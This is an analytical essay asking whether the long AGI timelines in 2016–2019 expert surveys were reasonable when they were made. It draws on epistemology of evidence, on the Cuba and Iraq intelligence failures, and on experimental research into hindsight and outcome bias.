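# Judging whether a wrong forecast was reasonable when it was made: the long AGI timelines of 2018

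## What AI researchers expected in 2018, and in what sense they were wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In 2018, most AI researchers who gave a date for AGI expected it to arrive in the middle of the century or later. Progress since then has been much faster than they expected. They may have been unreasonable, or they may have reasoned well and met an outcome that the evidence of the time made unlikely. Judging which requires knowing what they believed, which was more complicated than a single date.

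A *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI, or something close to it, arrives. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. The median is 2061, which means the person thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after that date as before it. People will report that this person "expects AGI in 2061", which leaves out the 10% chance of early arrival and makes that year sound likely. The other 40 percentage points are spread over the 36 years between the two dates, just over one point a year on average, so the person would bet heavily against arrival in 2061 itself. A *long timeline* here means one whose median is mid-century or later.

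### The 2016 survey

The figures in that example are the real pooled answer from the main record of expert timelines before 2020, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 of them (21%) responded. The central question was about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The full wording, given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), excluded tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and instructed respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI is a higher bar than AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper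 as well as better.

Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each person's points and then averaged the distributions. The result was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years (2025) and a 50% chance within 45 (2061). Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls and that another reasonable method moves the median by a few years. The difference between 2058 and 2061 is therefore too small to base a conclusion on.

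The wording of the question mattered far more. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "full automation of labour" instead, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. These respondents gave it a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138. This is very odd, because occupations are made of tasks, so if machines beat people at every task, every occupation can be automated. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the respondents put it 77 years later. The people who got this version had first answered questions about particular jobs, and thinking about jobs such as surgeon and truck driver one at a time apparently makes full automation seem further off.

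The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the *fixed-probabilities* framing). The other half gave the chance of arrival within a set number of years (*fixed years*). Both versions should give points on the same probability curve. Yet AI Impacts reports that the median respondent asked for a year put the 50% point 40 years away, while the median respondent asked about 40 years gave a probability of 30%. Where both effects combined, the gap was implausibly large. The median answer for the chance of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation of labour.

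Most respondents probably had no settled forecast, and many probably made one up on the spot. A third said they had given little or very little thought to when HLMI would arrive. They also disagreed widely. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a pooled median of 30 years, against 74 for those who had studied in North America, yet more than half of all respondents guessed that they did not differ much from the typical AI researcher. The 2061 figure is therefore imprecise, and "what the experts believed" is partly a product of averaging. Still, the survey used four versions of the question (HLMI or full automation, years or probabilities), and none produced a median answer earlier than the mid-2050s.

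### The surveys of 2018 and 2019

Two later surveys were done closer to 2018. In the summer of 2018 Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, collected 164 complete responses from people attending three AI conferences. In the autumn of 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of the two conferences Grace and colleagues had used, and reported forecasts from 296 of them.

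| Survey | Year of answers | What had to become possible | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Full automation of labour | 2138 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 90% of the tasks people are paid for, at a typical human's level | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 99% of those tasks | 2068 |
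| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |

Part of the gap between the two dates for roughly 90% of tasks, 2043 and 2060, is probably an artefact of how the surveys were done. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited over a quarter of their respondents at a conference on human-level AI, and those attendees gave earlier dates than the rest. They also used only the fixed-probabilities framing, which Zhang and colleagues found to shorten timelines by 57%.

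Experts' forecasts changed little between the 2016 and 2019 surveys and showed no sign of moving earlier. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own method, the median was 2058, compared with 2060 for the new sample, even though the new definition was easier to meet. They also surveyed the original respondents again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the median moved from 2062 to 2076, but in a group that small, the shift could be due to chance.

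Experts also gave later dates than non-experts did, which suggests they were not merely echoing the public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which two groups of specialists gave medians of 2065 and 2061. The non-experts, who were online readers of an article about a poker-playing program, gave a median of 2039.

### How things stand in December 2026

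Progress since then is easiest to measure in mathematics. In 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. He was more optimistic about it than most of the forecasting panel he sat on, but AI reached 94% by September 2026, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By his account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

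Forecasts have shortened to match. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting AGI early. Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI is doing some of the research. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own models had put the chance of a speed-up of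 this size by November at under 4%, so it surprised forecasters with short timelines as well as those with long ones. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who say that superintelligent AI may come as soon as next year.

A 2016 survey asked about the automation of various jobs, including that of AI researcher. According to AI Impacts, respondents who were asked when there would be an even chance of automating that job gave a median answer of 50 years. Those who were asked for probabilities instead gave medians of 0% within ten years and 1% within twenty.

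Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) interpret the present differently from the AI Futures Project. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose success is easy to check, where AI has advanced fast, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers without hesitation. The argument about organisations concerns adoption, which respondents to the HLMI question were told to ignore, so it does little to support the 2018 forecasts. The gap in open-ended work is directly relevant, because HLMI could still be a long way off if that gap is real and lasts.

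### What has failed, and what has not

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Tests alone do not settle the matter either. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Specialists disputed OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* observes that the term "AGI" has drifted from its technical meaning.

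The median forecast of 2061 has not been proved wrong, because there is no agreement that AGI has arrived and 2061 is still 35 years away. The systems that Huang and Brockman were praising also fall short of the definition of HLMI. Even an undisputed arrival of HLMI in 2027 would not strictly contradict the pooled forecast of 2016, which put the chance of arrival by then at a little over 10%.

Researchers were wrong about the pace of progress. Those surveyed in 2016 predicted dates for 32 narrower milestones as well as for HLMI, and a good part of the progress toward HLMI has been much faster than they expected. One milestone was for AI to routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, which respondents gave even odds of happening by about 2059, some 43 years after the survey. Perhaps the most telling evidence that they misjudged the pace is that researchers have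 since changed their forecasts. In the fourteen months between AI Impacts' previous survey and its 2023 survey, the expected time to human-level performance fell by between one and five decades, depending on the question.

The forecasters were wrong in the sense that AI's abilities advanced much faster between 2018 and 2026 than they thought likely. The 2061 median could still turn out about right if progress stalls short of HLMI, although nobody with that median foresaw the first decade. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters, including Todd, expected.

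### Three beliefs that pass as "long timelines"

The phrase "long timelines" covers at least three different views, and how strongly a faster pace of progress counts against a person depends on which view they held.

Some people thought AGI would most likely arrive mid-century or later, but gave a serious probability, say 10%, to its arrival within a decade or so. The pooled 2016 forecast has this shape, but that doesn't show that the typical respondent held this view. An average of many curves can show a 10% chance within nine years because a minority put the chance high while most put it near zero. The framing effect also makes it hard to tell how open the typical respondent was to early arrival. The median respondent asked to name a year for a 10% chance of HLMI put it 15 years away, while the median respondent asked about the next ten years gave HLMI a probability of 1%.

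Others confidently denied that anything of the kind would come soon. Bad luck can explain why a late median looks wrong after a decade of fast progress, but it can't excuse a probability of zero. The 0% for automating AI research within ten years was such a denial, at least if the respondents meant it literally and were not rounding down. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 15 of the 164 people who finished gave at least one date more than 5,000 years off, which the researchers took to mean "never". Certainty was common in this population generally. Of 157 experts, 41 answered 0% or 100% to at least one question about the next few years, such as whether highly autonomous cars would be available by the end of 2019.

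The remaining belief was that AGI needed ideas nobody yet had, and that existing methods would not get there however far people pushed them. Traces of this belief appear in the 2016 survey, where 74 respondents described what they thought was the main misunderstanding behind public worries about AI. AI Impacts counted 13 who said that people underestimate how far off AGI is at the current rate, 9 who said that people underestimate the distance to general or open-ended ability, and only 2 who said that people overestimate the distance.

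But a researcher could believe that AGI required undiscovered ideas without knowing when they would be found. It might take a century or less than a year. Taken alone, that belief is a reason to spread probability widely, including over the early years, and Grace and colleagues acknowledged that progress which depends on breakthroughs may be intrinsically harder to predict. To conclude that AGI was decades away, a researcher in 2018 also had to believe that such ideas turn up slowly, and needed separate evidence for that.

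## What makes a forecast reasonable

A forecast is *reasonable ex ante* if the evidence available before anyone knew the outcome supported its probabilities. Evidence supports a probability if it makes the claim that probable, and it can make a false claim very probable. Someone who gives a fair die a one in six chance of landing on six has made the right forecast, even if the die then lands on six.

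Nobody could calculate the chance of AGI like the odds on a die, so a judge has to look at what evidence people had and how they handled it. The English mathematician William Clifford gives the best-known example in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner has reason to doubt that his old emigrant ship is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that the ship has come through many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

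Suppose a different owner pays for the overhaul and hires competent surveyors, who pass the ship as sound. The ship then sinks because of a flaw that no survey would have found. His belief was false and people died, but he had good grounds for it. The sinking doesn't make his belief unreasonable, just as a safe arrival wouldn't have excused the careless owner.

### Accuracy, calibration, blame and good decisions

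The two shipowners show that being reasonable is different from being accurate. It is also different from being calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and the usual way to find out is to look at many such judgements together. But a good record over many forecasts doesn't make each of them reasonable. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning without looking at the sky is perfectly calibrated, but her forecast is unreasonable on a morning of black clouds.

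Whether a forecaster deserves blame is also a separate question from whether the forecast was reasonable. A survey respondent who had barely thought about HLMI may have given a date with little to support it, but that was hardly a serious wrong. Clifford is stricter, and says that a man too busy to study a question "should have no time to believe". But giving an answer on a questionnaire is not quite the same as believing it, and much less depends on the answer than on the safety of a ship.

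A reasonable belief can lead to a bad decision, because a decision also depends on what is at stake. A shipowner who is justifiably 95% sure that his ship is sound still shouldn't send families to sea with a 5% chance of drowning. People also tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know what the decider knew, which is called outcome bias.

### Whose evidence counts

"The evidence of the time" could mean what the forecaster knew, what the forecaster would have known after looking into the matter properly, or what anyone at the time knew.

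The argument for judging a forecast only by the evidence the forecaster had is that nobody can reason from facts they don't have. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes a 1985 statement of this position by the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who tied justification to the evidence a person has, "however one came to possess that evidence". They accepted the awkward consequence that irresponsible behaviour can produce a justified belief. For example, a researcher who avoids reading her rivals' papers may find it easier to be reasonable in believing they are getting nowhere, because the belief only has to fit what she knows.

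Clifford's second story suggests the standard of proper inquiry. Some islanders publicly accuse the followers of a minority religion of stealing children. A commission finds the accused innocent, and the accusers "might easily have obtained" the evidence of their innocence if they had tried. In *Should have known*, Goldberg (2017) says that a person should have known something if other people have, or would have, legitimate expectations about what that person knows, if meeting those expectations requires knowing it, and if the person doesn't know it. He claims, controversially, that this can be true even of someone whose evidence at the time left them in no position to know. For example, a patient can expect her doctor to know about last month's drug recall even if the doctor hasn't opened the letter announcing it.

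Mona Simion explains that, in Goldberg's view, such expectations are legitimate because people share information and work together, and so are entitled to rely on one another. But Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, argues that a standard based on social expectations is too weak. It could be too weak for AI forecasting. In 2018 people expected an AI researcher to know the literature of her own subfield, but few expected her to have studied the pace of the whole field. If people expect little of a profession, all its members can be ignorant without any of them falling short of the standard.

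The widest standard judges a forecast against everything anyone knew at the time, which in AI would include unpublished results inside companies. This standard has several versions. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguishes between what an intelligence agency collected, what it could have collected with the means it had, and what it might have collected had it made different choices years earlier.

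A forecast can be reasonable by one standard and unreasonable by another, as an invented case shows. In 2018, a specialist in robot grasping gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving within twenty years. Progress in her own field is slow, and 3% is about right given what she knows. A week of reading would have raised her estimate to 10%, because she would have learned that neighbouring fields were moving fast and that many colleagues took early arrival seriously. Meanwhile, a company has secretly built a much larger version of the most promising system, and it has failed. Anyone who had done that reading and also knew of the failure would have put the chance at 3%. Her forecast is therefore reasonable given the evidence she had, too low given what proper inquiry would have shown her, and about right given all the evidence anyone had.

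The pooled evidence is useful for asking whether anyone could have foreseen an event, but it is a poor test of a person because it would give the specialist credit for a failed experiment she had never heard of. Proper inquiry is the fairest standard for someone who published a forecast or advised others based on one, while a survey respondent should be judged by something closer to the evidence in hand. Whoever applies proper inquiry already knows which facts turned out to matter, and will be tempted to say that any decent inquiry would have found them. To avoid this, the judge has to decide what a conscientious person would have read in 2018 without first asking which papers proved important.

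### Does the evidence allow only one answer?

Suppose two people in 2018 had read the same papers, and one gave a median of 2040 for AGI and the other 2090. Philosophers disagree about whether both could have been reasonable. *Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim, and *permissivists* reject it. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that defenders of uniqueness define it differently. In Roger White's version, there is always one rational attitude to take. In Feldman's, the evidence justifies at most one, and possibly none.

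Uniqueness is the harder view to defend, because a single case in which the evidence permits two attitudes would refute it. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* describes one reply, which is that the people in the supposed counterexamples don't have the same evidence. This reply has some force for AI. Two researchers who have read the same papers have still built different systems and watched different projects fail, and what they learned is evidence, even if they can't easily put it into words.

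In *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?*, Willard-Kyle (2016) argues that two people with the same evidence can rationally reach contradictory beliefs. Part of his argument is that people with different interests don't have to endorse all the same hypotheses. A computer hardware researcher might take seriously the idea that AGI will arrive once computers match the brain's processing power, while a linguist might focus on what machines fail to understand.

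If uniqueness is true, at least one of the two forecasters in 2018 was mistaken, unless their evidence differed. Most respondents to the 2016 survey would have been mistaken too, because their answers were so scattered. This counts against the people who gave early dates as much as those with long timelines, and it doesn't show who was right. *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness* also defends a milder version, in which uniqueness describes ideal rationality and people who fall short of it can still be rational to some degree.

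If permissivism is true, both forecasters may have been reasonable, and a good argument for 2040 does not show that forecasting 2090 was unreasonable. But permissivism doesn't make every answer acceptable, so someone defending a long timeline still has to show that the forecast was reasonable.

This dispute matters less for judging the 2018 forecasts than it may seem. A believer in mild uniqueness asks how far a forecast was from the ideal one, and a permissivist asks whether it was outside the permitted range, but both have to decide how far apart reasonable forecasts could be given the evidence. The evidence about AGI in 2018 was thin enough that reasonable medians could plausibly have been decades apart. It is much harder to argue that 10% and 0.01% were both reasonable probabilities of early arrival, because they differ by a factor of a thousand and anyone who says 0.01% is claiming to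 know a great deal.

### Direction and confidence

Every forecast has a *direction*, the outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely, and a *confidence*, the probability they give that outcome. Two researchers who say AGI probably won't arrive before 2050 agree on direction even if one is 60% sure and the other 99.9% sure. Evidence can support a forecast's direction without supporting nearly as much confidence as the forecaster has.

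Overconfidence is common. Friedman collected 63,130 probability judgements from 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time, and 96% of them would have done better if they had been less certain about every judgement. They were answering survey questions from intuition, so the results may not apply to careful professional assessments, but the AI researchers were also answering surveys.

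Two famous failures of American intelligence show how the distinction works in practice.

#### Missiles in Cuba

Sherman Kent ran the CIA office that drafted forecasts for all the US intelligence agencies. On 19 September 1962, the agencies issued an estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. On 14 October, the US photographed missiles there from the air.

In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) admitted that the estimate "came down on the wrong side" but defended the reasoning. When his office wrote it, there was no evidence that missiles were on their way. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports from observers in Cuba that could be connected with strategic weapons. Kent thought at most three of them should have raised the alarm, and none of those three had arrived by 19 September.

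Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from the past. Soviet leaders had been cautious throughout the Cold War. Americans were outraged at having a communist government in Cuba, and Moscow presumably knew it, so putting missiles there would be a reckless gamble. Kent's main defence is that the deployment was indeed reckless. The United States reacted as his analysts had expected, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to back down. In Kent's view, no method of estimating can be expected to predict when an opponent is about to make a dramatic mistake.

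The CIA's own introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, a collection of his essays, calls the episode one of the greatest blunders of its kind. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007) makes the most precise objection. The analysts' argument assumed that Moscow understood how angry Americans were, and Smith finds no sign that they ever examined this assumption. The American reaction, which Kent treats as a vindication, confirmed only that the analysts understood their own country. Khrushchev had calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. Raymond Garthoff, who also studied the crisis, blames the error chiefly on a lack of "estimative empathy", meaning that the analysts failed to see how much the Soviets wanted the missiles for defence and deterrence.

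John McCone, the director of Central Intelligence and Kent's superior, dissented, having said on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk. Stanford FSI's *Failing History* summarises the political scientist Amy Zegart's argument that intelligence agencies' preference for consensus led them to play down dissent in both 1962 and 2002. McCone was right, but that alone doesn't show that his belief had better support than Kent's, and Smith notes that some who were there found his arguments unconvincing. The analysts called the possibility "highly unlikely", but McCone's dissent shows that somebody well informed took it seriously, which is a reason not to describe it that way.

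Most of this gave the analysts reason to be less confident in their estimate, rather than to predict the opposite. Smith himself thinks checking the assumption might have led them to qualify their prediction, but calls it debatable whether they would have changed their minds about Khrushchev. Even Kent allowed that the later reports could have justified softening "highly unlikely".

#### Weapons in Iraq

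In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, it emerged that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended years before. Jervis, who studied the failure for the US government, concluded that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have fundamentally changed their conclusion.

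Jervis's reason is that the false story explained the evidence better than the true one. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before, had the money and skilled staff to make more, and was obstructing weapons inspectors at the risk of being overthrown. It now seems that he was keeping up the appearance of having weapons to deter Iran and hold on to power at home. Jervis found nobody who had proposed anything close to this before the war, even among its opponents. He says the evidence was good enough to win a civil suit, where a claim only has to be more likely than not, but not to convict in a criminal trial.

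Analysts of Iraq's weapons programs became too certain partly because they overestimated how many independent sources they had and paid too little attention to the absence of evidence that should have turned up. The public then received an even more confident version of their estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that, before publishing it, officials had removed a summary of confidence levels, including "low confidence" about when Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction. Where whole agencies had disagreed, the published text attributed a view only to "most analysts".

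The main objection is that the analysts' reasoning was not honest inquiry. Rovner (2012) blames the flawed estimates on pressure from policymakers who wanted a case for war. If he is right, the analysts resemble Clifford's shipowner, who also reached the conclusion that suited him, and the plausibility of their conclusion is no excuse. Jervis answers that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed the same thing, and that the American agencies resisted similar pressure to link Saddam to the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is a good reply to the charge that pressure determined what the analysts concluded, but Jervis concedes that the political atmosphere encouraged excessive certainty.

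A second difficulty is that a judgement that was reasonable in October 2002 may have stopped being reasonable by March 2003. In the last month before the war, Saddam finally cooperated with the inspectors, and they found no weapons programmes. Yet neither American nor British intelligence reconsidered, which Jervis (2017) himself calls a puzzle in *The mother of all post-mortems*. Similarly, a researcher who formed a long timeline in 2016 and repeated it in 2018 should have taken into account the evidence that appeared in between.

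Jervis also suggests testing such verdicts by asking whether the critics would have made the same complaints if the forecast had come true. He thinks that if inspectors had found weapons in Iraq, hardly anyone would have noticed that the analysts had been too certain, although the analysts would have been just as much at fault. Similarly, anyone who meant the 0% for automating AI research literally was overconfident on the day of the survey, and would have been equally overconfident if AI had made no progress since.

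Any failed forecast could be excused by saying it should have been "less certain, but not reversed". That defence only works if someone can list the evidence that favoured the wrong answer at the time, as Kent and Jervis both do. A defender of long timelines needs a similar list for 2018, and has to defend the probability given to early AGI separately from the median.

### Acting on a small chance

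Clifford thought that people often have a duty to act on probabilities even when the evidence doesn't justify belief. He also observed that the shipowner in his example could have had his ship examined even if he was certain she was sound. Levi (2004) similarly argued in *Uncertainty and WMD* that even flawless intelligence about Iraq would not have made the choice between war and peace obvious.

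A long timeline doesn't settle whether to prepare now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within twenty years and cause a loss, and that preparing now would prevent 10% of that loss. Preparing is then worth up to 1% of the loss (10% × 10%), which is an enormous sum if the loss is large enough. This calculation doesn't depend on the median date, which could be 2045 or 2090.

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, reasoned along these lines in 2016 about "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, possibly without matching people at everything. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that nobody could forecast its arrival with high certainty. But he put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at "at least 10% with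 moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness", meaning that he was fairly comfortable with 10% as a minimum and very comfortable with 1%.

That was enough for the organisation to commit more of its senior staff's time to AI than to any other focus area that year. According to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), it did so "because we see a risk worth taking", rather than because it was confident about how the future would go.

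Karnofsky's minimum was no bolder than AI researchers' forecasts. The pooled 2016 forecast gave the same 10% chance to HLMI, a harder target, in less than half the time. Someone could have accepted that forecast, including its late median, and still seen good reason to prepare. The late median alone did not justify doing nothing, but people's failure to prepare doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable.

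A small probability of danger doesn't justify every precaution, however. Kent warned against estimates that list the worst things an opponent could do, because readers either stop listening or get scared and choose a bad policy. Many dangers have a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and preparing for one uses money and attention that could go to another. Whether to prepare for AGI in 2018 therefore also depended on how bad the outcome might be, how much early work could help, and what else the same people could have done.

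## How knowing the result distorts judgement: hindsight bias and outcome bias

Anyone who judges the 2018 forecasts today knows what happened over the following eight years. Psychologists have measured two ways such knowledge distorts judgement. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable after learning that it happened. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by its result.

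A medical case shows the difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. His doctor goes ahead and the man dies. Because he died, an observer with hindsight bias thinks that the risk must have been well above 8% and that the doctor should have seen this. An observer with outcome bias accepts the figure of 8% and would have praised the decision if the man had lived, but calls it a bad decision because he died. Baron and Hershey, who present this case in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), point out that the two effects can add up. A death can make the decision look worse both directly and by making the risk seem higher.

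The same distinction applies to forecasts. A reader in 2026 who thinks the evidence available in 2018 supported a 50% chance of rapid progress may be showing hindsight bias. A reader who accepts that the evidence supported only a 10% chance, but still thinks less of the people who said 10%, is showing outcome bias.

### Misremembering one's own forecast

The most direct way to measure hindsight bias is to ask people for a forecast, wait for the outcome, and then ask them what they had forecast. Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974) reports the first well-known test. In 1972, before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked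 the students to recall their original estimates, and then to mark which events they believed had happened.

About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had.

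Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers. According to these lines, students who had originally given an event a 20% chance typically remembered saying about 61% if they thought it had happened, and about 20% if they thought it had not. Judging by the predictions they remembered, very little about the trips had surprised them.

People who say in 2026 that they always expected AI to move fast may therefore be sincere but mistaken. For the researchers who answered the 2016 survey, nobody has to rely on memory, because their answers are on record. But a reader of that record can still misjudge what they should have said.

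### Judging what other people could have known

The other main design deals with that problem by comparing people who know the outcome with people who don't. The classic example is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group learned nothing about how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as fact, so three of them read a false ending. All five groups then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

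| Ending of the war | Average estimate by students told no ending | Average estimate by students told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment using four events, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the proportional effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. False endings raised the probabilities as much as true ones, so the students can't simply have been noticing clues in the passage that pointed to the real ending.

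The ending students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group of students, those told no ending rated this fact's importance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. The same shift makes it hard to say now what a conscientious researcher should have read in 2018, because equally promising papers that led nowhere are easy to forget.

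Fischhoff himself raised the objection that an outcome can be evidence of how probable it was. Someone who draws a blue ball from an urn without knowing the mix of colours has reason to think that blue was more likely than it had seemed. The students who were told that the British had won may likewise have reasonably learned something about colonial wars. The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended hindsight along similar lines.

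Two further experiments avoid this difficulty. Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of other students who had not known it. The correct answer in both experiments was whatever people without the information actually said, so learning about colonial wars from the ending could not justify a different estimate. Knowing the ending still raised the estimates by 9.2 points in the first experiment and 8.7 in the second, and neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8. The students could not set aside what they knew, and they overestimated how well people without that knowledge would have foreseen the ending.

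### How large the effect is, and whether it replicates

Researchers have since run the experiment in many forms. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average of *d* = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

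An earlier review, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991), covered 122 studies and found an average correlation of *r* = .17, which it called small. It estimated that the bias might change no one's decisions, and at most those of 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task and on what people learned about the outcome. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of .17 equals a *d* of about 0.35, so the two reviews nearly agree on the size of the effect. The disagreement is mostly over whether to call an effect of that size small or large. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues' *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (2012) cites the figure of 0.39 as showing that the effect is "large and pervasive".

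Both reviews found that "almanac" questions, such as the distance between two cities, produce unusually large effects. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are more like judging an old forecast. Their average may also be too high because only 12 of their 95 studies were unpublished. If researchers who found no bias were less likely to publish, the missing results would have lowered the average.

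Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.60 among 890 participants, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's public record of replications. They also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 experiment on judgements about the future, and found an effect of 0.40 among 608 participants, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

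Seda and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same "ignore what you know" experiment with 431 people in Brazil. Their preregistered study found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. An unplanned analysis pooling all their comparisons found a small effect of 0.12, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.37. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but it may not be independent, since Pinto also looked at depressive symptoms and described the result in almost the same words.

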